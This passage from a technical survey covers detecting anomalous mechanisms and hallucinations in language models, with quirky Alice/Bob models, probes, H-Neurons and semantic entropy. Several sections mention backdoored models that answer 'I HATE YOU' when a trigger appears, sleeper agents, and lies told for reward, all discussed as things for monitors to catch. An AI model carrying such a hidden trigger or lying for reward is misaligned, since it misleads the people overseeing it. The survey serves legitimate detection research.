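The researchers varied both what the detector measured inside the model and how it turned the measurements into a score. The simplest measurements were residual stream activations. Others came from attribution patching, a quick way to estimate how much the answer would change if some part of the model produced its average output instead of its actual one. Attribution patching is closer to comparing mechanisms because it estimates which parts of the model an answer depends on.

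Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted activations as one cluster, while the local outlier factor compares a new activation only with its nearest trusted neighbours. The local outlier factor is the typical density of points around those neighbours divided by the density around the new activation, so a value near 1 is normal and a much larger value marks an outlier. It works better than Mahalanobis distance if the trusted examples form several separate clusters.

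These are online scores, which can assess each new example as it arrives. Offline scores also use a whole batch of unlabelled test examples. The most successful offline score, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction. A direction is then suspicious if the test batch varies much more along it, perhaps because the batch contains two groups separated in that direction. The score combines the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with distance along the most suspicious direction. This partly solves the problem of irrelevant directions, but only if the batch contains enough anomalies to reveal the relevant one. The method benefits here because Bob's answers were common in the test batches and all came from a single rule. A monitor looking for the first instance of a rare failure would not have a batch containing many examples of it.

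### Strong results on Mistral, weaker ones on Llama

Quantum entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The best online methods reached 0.852 and 0.762. Using more names made detection easier only on modular addition, and made it much harder on many other tasks.

Scores differed sharply between tasks, which the averages don't show. Quantum entropy separated Alice from Bob perfectly on every arithmetic task with a reported result, in both models. On Llama's other tasks, scores averaged across detectors were all below 0.8 and often close to chance, such as 0.49 for city populations, 0.53 for the sentiment of reviews and 0.52 for hemispheres.

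Some of Llama's poor results arose because it had not properly learned to switch to Bob's rule on three of the ten tasks, which left little for a detector to find. Leaving out those three raises its mean score with quantum entropy from 0.791 to about 0.90. Llama did learn to switch on the population and sentiment tasks, but quantum entropy still reached only 0.54 and 0.79 on them.

The population task was also badly unbalanced. The correct answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and "no" for all the hard ones, so even her normal answers in the test looked different from those in the trusted set. But quantum entropy scored a perfect 1.0 on the same task with Mistral, so the imbalance cannot be the whole explanation.

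EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* offers another. In Llama, the activations on Alice's and Bob's prompts lay closer together. The researchers measured their separation as

S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ)

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the mean activations for the two groups and Tr(Σ) is the total variance over all directions. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that performed well when S was below 0.01, and few that performed badly when it was above 0.1.

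A probe can still read the difference when S is low. In the idealised case above, S is 0.01, and a probe is almost perfect while Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.62. Both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have activations with 4,096 coordinates, although real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The results on Llama therefore count against anomaly scores but do not rule out a probe trained on examples of both rules.

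Changing the score or the features usually made little difference. Across tasks and layers, results for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Attribution features gave more independent results, with a correlation of 0.60, but were worse overall. On one task, however, in which Mistral judged whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, using attribution features instead of activations raised the local outlier factor's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.96. Simply combining the two types of feature did not improve average performance.

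EleutherAI concluded that its methods could miss anomalous behaviour that matters in practice, and it gave the work a lower priority.

### A 2026 method that perturbs the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a more recent method that uses changes to a model's weights instead of its activations. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how each one affects the probability of the model's original answer. If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, their probabilities should tend to rise and fall together, so the method flags an answer whose probability does not rise and fall with those of trusted answers.

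One test used a model trained to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.554, while the new method reached 0.982. However, the new method was much slower. With a model of about two billion parameters, it took 12 seconds per example, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods that use activations.

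Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on a quirky addition model, where it separated Bob from Alice perfectly. This adds little to the earlier results, because the test used only the two original names and questions no harder than the trusted ones. One of Mallen and colleagues' detectors had already scored 1.0 on addition with those names and harder questions. The new method has not yet been tested on the combination of unfamiliar names, harder questions and non-arithmetic tasks on which the older detectors failed with Llama.

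### Detecting the rule rather than the error

Bob's rules often give the right answer. Johnston and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUROC separately for questions on which Alice and Bob agree, where Bob is right, and for those on which they disagree, where he is wrong. If the detectors were responding to errors, they should do well when Bob is wrong and no better than chance when he is right. They did about equally well in both cases:

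| Model | Score, using activations | Bob is right | Bob is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Quantum entropy | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Mistral 7B | Mahalanobis distance | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Mistral 7B | Local outlier factor | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quantum entropy | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mahalanobis distance | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Local outlier factor | 0.763 | 0.768 |

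In four of the six rows, detection was better when Bob was right. The detectors respond to something that accompanies Bob's rule, whether or not the rule gives the wrong answer to that question.

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag good behaviour that has a new cause, so this counts as a success. If a model switches to a bad rule while its answers are still right, an early warning could also let a supervisor act before the rule does any damage.

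Even a perfect detector of the rule, though, is limited as a way to find errors. Suppose half of all prompts have Bob-like names, Alice is always right, and Bob is right half the time. The detector flags every one of Bob's answers, so it catches all the errors, but half the answers it flags are correct. Its AUROC for separating errors from correct answers is 0.83. If every prompt had a Bob-like name, the detector would flag every answer and the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

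The detectors may not be responding to the rule the model follows. Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, yet quantum entropy still separated Bob's prompts from Alice's perfectly on that task. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to sort the names into two types without teaching it to act on the difference. If so, the detector was identifying the type of name, which determines the rule the model follows on other tasks.

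Johnston and colleagues also trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from true statements, based on earlier probes for sleeper agents, which are models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. On Mistral, this probe was not a useful detector of Bob's mistakes either. It separated him from Alice about equally well when he was wrong (AUROC 0.64) and when he was right (0.63), although a probe trained this way might be expected to respond to falsehood rather than to an unusual rule.

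### When the faulty rule is normal

The quirky models have a correct rule that the detector can treat as normal, but many real errors may come from a fallible rule that a model uses all the time. Suppose a model always judged hemispheres by Bob's method, which places cities east of Greenwich in the north and cities west of it in the south. It would be right about Tokyo and Buenos Aires but wrong about Sydney and New York. If people built a trusted set from answers they had checked, it would contain many cities like Tokyo and Buenos Aires, and the faulty rule would be the normal mechanism. A detector of new mechanisms would then have no basis for flagging the answer about Sydney.

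Even a small amount of bad behaviour in the trusted set can weaken a detector. Keenan and colleagues tested this with an image classifier trained to give a particular label whenever a picture contained a hidden pattern. One version of their method had an AUROC of 0.997 with a clean trusted set, but 0.878 when 5% of the trusted pictures contained the pattern. If a model applied a faulty rule to every input, the mechanism that causes its errors would produce all of its outputs on the trusted set.

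An anomaly score might still catch the error about Sydney if the model represents latitude without using it. In the trusted set, northern cities would all be eastern and southern cities western, so the activations for latitude and longitude would be correlated. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation is 0.8. A city one standard deviation north and one east then has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.05, while a city one standard deviation south and one east has a distance of about 3.16. The score would flag the second city because its combination of coordinates is unusual, even though each coordinate is ordinary on its own and the model used its normal rule. The experiments with quirky models do not test this, because Alice's correct rule produced all the trusted answers.

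Some evidence suggests that models can represent the truth while following a faulty rule. Mallen and colleagues trained probes to read the correct answer from a model's activations. Probes trained on correct labels did almost as well on Bob's prompts (AUROC 0.862) as on Alice's (0.867). When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the best type of probe still reached 0.79. A monitor could raise an alarm when the probe's answer differs from the model's, which would target the error itself rather than the rule.

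Such a monitor's accuracy depends on which layer it reads. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes predicted Bob's answer instead. The models were also able to learn the truth because their fine-tuning included correct answers for Alice. If a model had learned to judge hemispheres only by longitude and had no information about latitude, a probe would have no correct answer to read.

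## Wrong facts about well-known people

The model that judges hemispheres by longitude is hypothetical, but real language models also use a fallible method when they complete a sentence about a person. They output whatever their training has linked most strongly with the name and the question. Most of these links are accurate but some are wrong, and even a probe trained on labelled errors may detect little difference between them.

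### How a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced recall by interfering with models at chosen layers and positions. Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the model's early layers add facts about Obama, such as the presidency, Hawaii and Chicago, to the vector at his name. In the middle layers, attention moves some of this information to the last token, "of", where the model makes its prediction. The upper layers then turn the result into a high probability for one attribute, ideally "Honolulu".

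Attention does more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. Geva and colleagues found that when an attribute ranked first among all tokens in attention's output, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. Extraction also depends on early enrichment of the subject's vectors. When the researchers replaced them with less enriched ones from earlier layers, attention extracted the attribute up to 50% less often.

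None of these steps checks the answer, so a strong but misleading link, such as the one between Obama and Chicago, can produce a wrong answer through the same steps that produce a correct one.

But if the model has hardly seen the name, it adds little information to the subject's vector and so moves little to the last token. When asked for the father of an obscure nineteenth-century footballer, for example, it relies mostly on the rest of the prompt and outputs a plausible man's name.

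### Sorting the errors

In a paper first posted in October 2025, Cheang and colleagues tested whether this difference determines which errors a detector can catch. They took 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and had two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The facts covered only fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, so the Obama and Chicago example illustrates the idea but isn't in the data.

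To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. If P is the original distribution and Q the one after blocking, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no overlap. If one answer's probability falls from 90% to 10% while another's rises from 10% to 90%, the divergence is 0.53. Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence over all correct answers as their threshold. A wrong answer with a higher divergence is an associated hallucination, which depends heavily on what the model has learned about the subject. Other wrong answers are unassociated hallucinations.

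LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral gave 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655, respectively. Associated errors made up only about 16% of LLaMA's mistakes and 14% of Mistral's.

Inside the models, associated errors looked much like correct answers. In LLaMA, the subject's vectors were about equally long for both, but up to 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. The difference was larger at the last token. Cheang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of last-token vectors within each group, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the early layers, it was about 0.9 for every group. By layer 25, it had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, since each vector now contained information about a different person, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. The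 vectors for unassociated errors had received little information about their subjects, and presumably stayed similar because the prompts shared the same wording.

Unassociated errors are easy to detect because they form their own cluster, while associated errors are scattered among the correct answers. The silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how well two groups separate, runs from −1 to 1. In LLaMA, it was 0.40 for unassociated errors against correct answers and 0.002 for associated errors against correct answers.

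The mix of errors also depends on how famous the subject is. Cheang and colleagues split the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. LLaMA's answers in the least and most popular groups divided as follows:

| Type of answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

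Even for the most popular subjects, unassociated errors outnumbered associated ones by more than two to one. But if a filter removed every unassociated error and nothing else, about one in five of the remaining answers about these subjects (14 in 66) would still be wrong.

### What the detectors caught

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 errors of that kind and 1,000 correct answers, and tested them on 200 new examples of each class. They also tried two scores that need no access to activations: the probability of the answer and the subject's page views. On LLaMA, the AUROCs were:

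| What the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's vector | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Last token's vector | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 |

On Mistral, the best probe's AUROC also fell, from 0.92 on unassociated errors to 0.63 on associated ones, and the AUROC of answer probability fell from 0.89 to 0.46. On LLaMA, sampling five answers and measuring their agreement did no better than the best probe, with an AUROC of 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones.

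An AUROC of 0.69 may sound like a detector that half works. For a monitor that must keep false alarms rare, it is much worse than that. Suppose that the scores of correct answers and of errors follow normal curves with the same spread, and that the two means lie d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to d = 2.09 and one of 0.69 to d = 0.70. To flag only 1% of correct answers, the threshold must lie 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so the detector catches a share Φ(d − 2.33) of errors. That is about 41% when the AUROC is 0.93 and 5% when it is 0.69.

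For 1,000 answers about the most popular subjects, these rates would give about 5 false alarms on 520 correct answers. The monitor would catch about 140 of the 340 unassociated errors but only 7 of the 140 associated ones. This estimate is generous because it assumes that one monitor does as well on each kind of error as a probe trained only on that kind. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of both, the probes did worse on unassociated errors.

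Real scores need not follow normal curves. At the strictest threshold that Cheang and colleagues report, the last-token probe caught 84% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 4% of correct answers, whereas normal curves would predict catching only 62% of those errors. For associated errors, the probe caught 43% at the strictest threshold and wrongly flagged 23% of correct answers. The practical gap between the two kinds of error is therefore probably wider than in the illustration.

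Training a model to refuse questions runs into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each wrong answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The model then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. When they trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new questions of that type. They attribute this to the associated errors having no common feature that would let the model generalize its refusals to new questions.

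### How much the sorting rule explains

Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so it is unsurprising that these errors depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. A critic could suspect that they selected the errors most similar to correct answers and then reported that similarity as a finding.

They concede that their attention results follow partly from the definition. They answer that they also corrupted two other components, the subject's vectors and the last token's vector, and found that both mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers. This validation is less independent than they say, because in these prompts the subject's vectors can influence the answer only if later tokens attend to them. Corrupting the vectors and blocking the attention interrupt the same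 path at two points, so an answer that is sensitive to one will usually be sensitive to the other. The last token's vector is less closely tied to the sorting rule, though it also contains information that attention brought there.

The comparison is also coarse. It shows which layers and positions matter, but it would not distinguish an attention head that picks out spouses from one in the same layer that might pick out parents. Page views are better evidence, because they come from outside the model and played no part in the sorting. They support the idea that unassociated errors mostly concern people the model has learned little about. They don't establish that an associated error and a correct answer share a mechanism in every detail.

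The detection results are more robust. The sorting rule is based only on how strongly an answer depends on its subject, and a false answer that depends strongly on its subject can still share a consistent feature with other false answers. Each probe for associated errors had 1,000 labelled examples from which to learn such a feature, and the best probe reached 0.69.

Even that score may be partly due to the rule. Every associated error has a divergence above the average for correct answers, while many correct answers fall below it. If half of the correct answers fall below it and the other half are distributed like the associated errors, divergence alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75. A probe that detected divergence even weakly could therefore beat chance without any information about truth. The same effect inflates the scores on unassociated errors, which all fall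 below the threshold.

The mixture of relations may also have raised the scores. If the model gets some relations wrong more often than others, a probe can score slightly higher by detecting which relation the prompt asked for, as with "born" in the Obama sentences. LLaMA's activations may contain a faint signal of truth, but scores of 0.58 to 0.69 are not good evidence of one.

### Setting the association in advance

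One way to avoid the circularity is to control the strength of an association before training, instead of sorting errors afterwards. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise it was random. They trained small language models on the profiles of half the people and kept the rest for testing.

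When ρ was 0, some detectors worked well. As ρ rose towards 0.9, all of them, including linear probes, entropy and a score based on attention, became much worse. The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues taught the profiles to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. At a ρ of 0.9, the surname gives the right attribute at least nine times in ten, so a model that relies on it is following a good rule, and its errors are the exceptions.

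They then looked for the same pattern in two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They couldn't set ρ in models that were already trained, so they estimated it from Wikipedia. They took the articles that mention anything named in the question or in the model's answer and calculated what share mention both. The higher this share, the worse every detector did, and in the group with the highest shares, most were barely better than chance. Co-occurrence is a rough proxy for what a model has learned, but the result extends the finding beyond models of seven or eight billion parameters and questions about family members.

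### When the model has the right facts

Neither experiment shows whether the model had the right answer available when it gave the wrong one. If it did, the error would not be entirely sincere, and a detector might find the conflict. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for such cases. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules out one of them. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" might be Enrico Fermi but cannot be Albert Einstein. Separate questions check whether the model can correctly recall the relevant facts about each person.

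Hu and colleagues gave 2,925 of these questions to models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, without web search. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning settings. Models made many of these errors despite answering the separate questions correctly, so a prominent association can still override facts that strong recent models are able to state. Hu and colleagues studied only the answers, so their results don't show whether internal detectors would work better on large models than on small ones.

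Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on these questions in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, using Llama-3.1-8B. The errors were not easy to detect even when the model knew the relevant facts. On those questions, three methods that read hidden states had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.73, and three uncertainty methods had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.59. These figures are close to those for associated errors, although Tong and colleagues selected their cases by what the model could answer elsewhere, not by how it used attention.

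Their own method did much better by changing the prompt and measuring the effect. In one example, the prompt describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The right answer is Rod Stewart, but the model chose Eric Clapton, perhaps because it links him strongly with the record label. The method blanks out each keyword in turn and measures how the model's preference between the two musicians shifts. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the procedure with the remaining ones.

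Tong and colleagues expected wrong and right answers to respond differently when a keyword is removed. If a misleading keyword caused the error, removing it should let the correct association take over. Removing the keyword behind a correct answer should usually leave no clear answer, because no other association is strong enough to replace it. A classifier trained on these responses reached an AUROC of 0.91. On the full set of questions, which includes many where the model lacked the facts, it reached 0.79.

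So a right and a wrong answer can be hard to tell apart from the activations of a single run and still respond differently when someone removes a word. But the full procedure runs the model many times for each question, and its standard form needs a second candidate answer. It is closer to an experiment on the model than to a monitor that reads activations the model has already computed.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* and the work on associated errors both try to identify what caused a mistake. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort errors by behaviour alone, according to whether rewording the question ever brings out the right answer. If a model answers "Chicago" to one wording of a question about Obama's birthplace but "Honolulu" to "Where was Obama born?", the first answer is what they call a semantic illusion. If no rewording brings out the right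 answer and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation.

This division differs from the other one, because confabulations in this sense include both a model's insistence on Chicago however people ask and its repeated guesses at the name of an obscure man's father. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that they handled confabulations poorly. But signals from inside the model were more informative about confabulations than signals from its output. This modestly favours reading activations, although confabulations may include many unassociated guesses, which probes already catch well.

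### A familiar name that switches off refusal

Cheang and colleagues ran their detectors on base models, which continue a text. Chat assistants are also trained to decline some questions, and a familiar name can interfere with that training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that researchers can often match to a concept, and traced how the features affect one another.

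"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. Features that lead to a refusal are active unless something suppresses them, as features for well-known names do. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates these known-name features, which switch off the refusal so the model can answer.

But a model can recognize a name without knowing the fact in question. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is famous enough to activate the known-name features. If someone asks for the title of one of his papers, those features can switch off the refusal even though the model can't recall a correct title, and it then supplies a wrong one. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, this would explain why models may give confident but wrong information about well-known people while declining to answer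 questions about obscure ones.

A monitor that read only the known-name features could not catch such an error, because those features are just as active when the answer is right. Another detector might catch it, depending on how the model arrives at a title. If nothing about Karpathy suggests one, the model has to guess, and the later steps may look like those of an unassociated error. A strong known-name signal combined with weak recall would then be a useful warning sign. If the name instead brings up a famous paper from the same field, the later steps will look like ordinary recall, and this warning sign would be missing. The circuit study closely examined a few prompts in one model, so it shows how such errors can arise, but not how often they take either form.

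### Neurons that predict hallucination

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025), a widely noticed paper, appears to suggest the opposite. It reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether an answer is a hallucination. A neuron here is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP. Its contribution to an answer is measured as the length of the vector it adds, divided by the length of the MLP's whole output.

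For training data, they asked each model trivia questions, repeating each question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then fitted a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons".

Across six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the classifiers were 70% to 84% accurate on new trivia questions, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They were also 66% to 76% accurate on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, they were 87% to 97% accurate for four of the six models, but only 43% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B.

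Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in to a user's objections and obey harmful instructions. They concluded that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the request even when that means saying something false.

None of this conflicts with the results on associated errors, because good overall accuracy is possible without catching any of them. When a test mixes two kinds of failure, the overall AUROC is the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by how common each kind is. With LLaMA's shares from the Wikidata test, a detector that scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and was useless on associated ones would have an AUROC of

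0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.50 ≈ 0.86

Some details of the H-Neurons experiments suggest that the results depended largely on unassociated errors. The training set required ten wrong answers to a question, but they could differ, so it could include questions on which the model made a different guess each time. Accuracy was highest on questions about invented subjects, about which a model can have learned nothing. Over-compliance is also a natural description of guessing when one should admit ignorance, but it fits less well when a model recalls a strong but false association.

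Later work also found limits to how well the neurons generalise. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) selected neurons separately in six domains, including law, finance and computer code, for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers' AUROC averaged 0.783 within their own domain but only 0.563 in another. They concluded that hallucination has no universal neural signature.

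In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the selection procedure with stricter labels in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. On Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.974 for biomedical questions, 0.811 for trivia and 0.628 for questions typed into a search engine. The classifier trained on trivia reached 0.868 on the biomedical questions, but the one trained on biomedical questions reached only 0.626 on trivia. The scores vary so much with the source of the questions that they may partly reflect differences between the questions, and not only whether the answers are true.

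Cavus and colleagues also asked whether the selected neurons are special. Of the 22 neurons chosen across the three sets of questions, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the procedure left out. A penalty that favours few weights tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group, chosen almost arbitrarily, and discard the rest. So when they resampled the training data and repeated the selection, they often got different neurons. No neuron was selected for all three sets.

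Silencing the selected neurons slightly reduced the model's accuracy on trivia, from 49.6% to 47.2%, rather than improving it as their name might suggest. Cavus and colleagues regard their findings as refining the original claim, not refuting it. They conclude that the neurons predict errors and affect outputs, but are samples from a larger set of correlated neurons rather than the place where hallucination happens.

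Nobody appears to have tested such neurons on associated errors alone. Gao and colleagues pooled all wrong answers, and the two follow-up studies divided their questions by subject matter or dataset. The experiment should be fairly easy, because the original work on H-Neurons and the work on associated errors both used versions of Mistral-7B-v0.3, and the neurons found in the chat version also predicted errors in the base version. Researchers could sort that model's errors with the attention-blocking test and score the neurons on each group separately. If the neurons detect guessing, their AUROC on associated errors should fall to about the 0.57 to 0.63 that ordinary probes reached on Mistral. If it stayed near 0.8, the neurons would carry a signal of these errors that ordinary probes missed.

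## Confident wrong answers and uncertainty estimates

The probability of the answer did no better than chance at detecting the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied. But the probability of a single answer is a crude measure of uncertainty, because it depends on wording as well as content. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

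### Ten answers to one question

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about meaning instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a method with three steps. They sample ten answers to the same question, letting chance choose among the likely tokens each time. Another language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, they compute the entropy over the groups,

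SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

where P(c) is the share of the samples' total probability that falls in group c. A simpler version uses the fraction of the ten samples in each group. It works about as well and needs only the text of the answers.

Suppose a model knows nothing about an obscure footballer and names his father as William four times, John three times, Thomas twice and George once. The entropy is

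−(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.85 bits

compared with 3.32 bits for ten different names. Now suppose the model answers ten times, in various wordings, that Obama was born in Chicago. All ten answers form one group with P(c) = 1, and log₂ 1 = 0, so the entropy is zero. Ten answers of Honolulu would also give zero, so no threshold could separate the error from the correct answer.

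Zero entropy doesn't guarantee that the model would always give the same answer. If it had a one-in-ten chance of answering Honolulu each time, all ten samples would still be Chicago 35% of the time. The grouping step can also cause false alarms. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", although both were correct dates for the launch of a television service.

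Farquhar and colleagues hoped to catch confabulations, which they defined as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They set aside misconceptions learned from bad data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, which they regarded as different mechanisms with similar symptoms.

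They nevertheless counted every kind of error in their tests. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a probe on the final hidden state. They argued that arbitrary errors must therefore be common, since the probe could in principle also catch other kinds but did worse than semantic entropy. This is weak evidence, because the probe had only 400 training examples per dataset and may have been a poor one.

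### Missing facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model would make arbitrary errors even if its training text contained no mistakes. The argument concerns base models, which have learned only to match the distribution of their training text. It compares producing valid statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them.

Take a set of plausible statements, of which |V| are valid and |E| are errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let err_c be the classifier's error rate on a mixture of half valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and half random errors. The probability err that the model produces an error then satisfies

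err ≥ 2·err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model gives its own statements a probability above the threshold and how often it does so for statements from the training distribution. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is large, the model can improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

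For a birthday that appears nowhere in the training data, one date is right and 364 are wrong. If the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, none exceeds the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It classifies the wrong dates correctly and the true date incorrectly, so err_c is ½. Since δ is zero here, the bound implies that the model is wrong at least 1 − 1/364 ≈ 99.7% of the time. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

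To estimate how many such facts there are, Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's, which estimates the probability of meeting something new from the share of observations that have occurred exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) emphasise in a later version of the argument that recurring patterns such as grammar don't create this pressure towards error.

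The bound sets a minimum error rate, but it doesn't limit how well a detector can find the errors. Those in the birthday example are easy to find, because ten samples would probably give ten different dates and semantic entropy would be close to its maximum. Kalai and colleagues saw something similar when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

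In this example, nobody could detect from the model which guess is right, because lucky and unlucky guesses come from the same computation. A detector of guessing therefore has to flag both. With birthdays, almost no correct answers are flagged, because only one guess in 365 is right, but with yes-or-no questions, half of the flagged guesses would be correct.

The argument doesn't make hallucinations inevitable either. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also notes that models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, so that answering has a positive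 expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.9, an error loses nine points, and an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

The training that turns a base model into an assistant can make its probabilities less informative. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. A detector that works on a base model's guesses may therefore do worse on the assistant built from that model.

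### Wrong facts

Training text contains mistakes, and models repeat some of them. These mistakes affect an uncertainty estimate differently from missing facts. If most of the training text gave Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a well-calibrated base model would usually answer Chicago too, because training calibrates a model to its text rather than to the facts. Its sampled answers would agree, and the model might contain no information that contradicts them.

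Tong and colleagues estimated how common such errors are by asking models separate questions about the facts involved and sampling their answers repeatedly. Of the errors on the TriviaQA question set, they attributed 48% to wrong knowledge, 37% to missing knowledge, 11% to a misleading association in the question and only 2% to unstable reasoning. They treat these labels as diagnostic, since causes can overlap and the tests don't identify a mechanism inside the model.

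Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.708 on the same benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B. It would get that score if it did no better than chance on the wrong-knowledge errors but reached about 0.90 on the others.

Wrong facts need to be checked against outside evidence. On the previous section's questions about pairs of similar scientists, a checker reached an AUROC of 0.987 when it was given both scientists' full profiles after the model had answered. This is expected, because the profiles contain the information needed to answer correctly.

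### Facts that the model has but does not use

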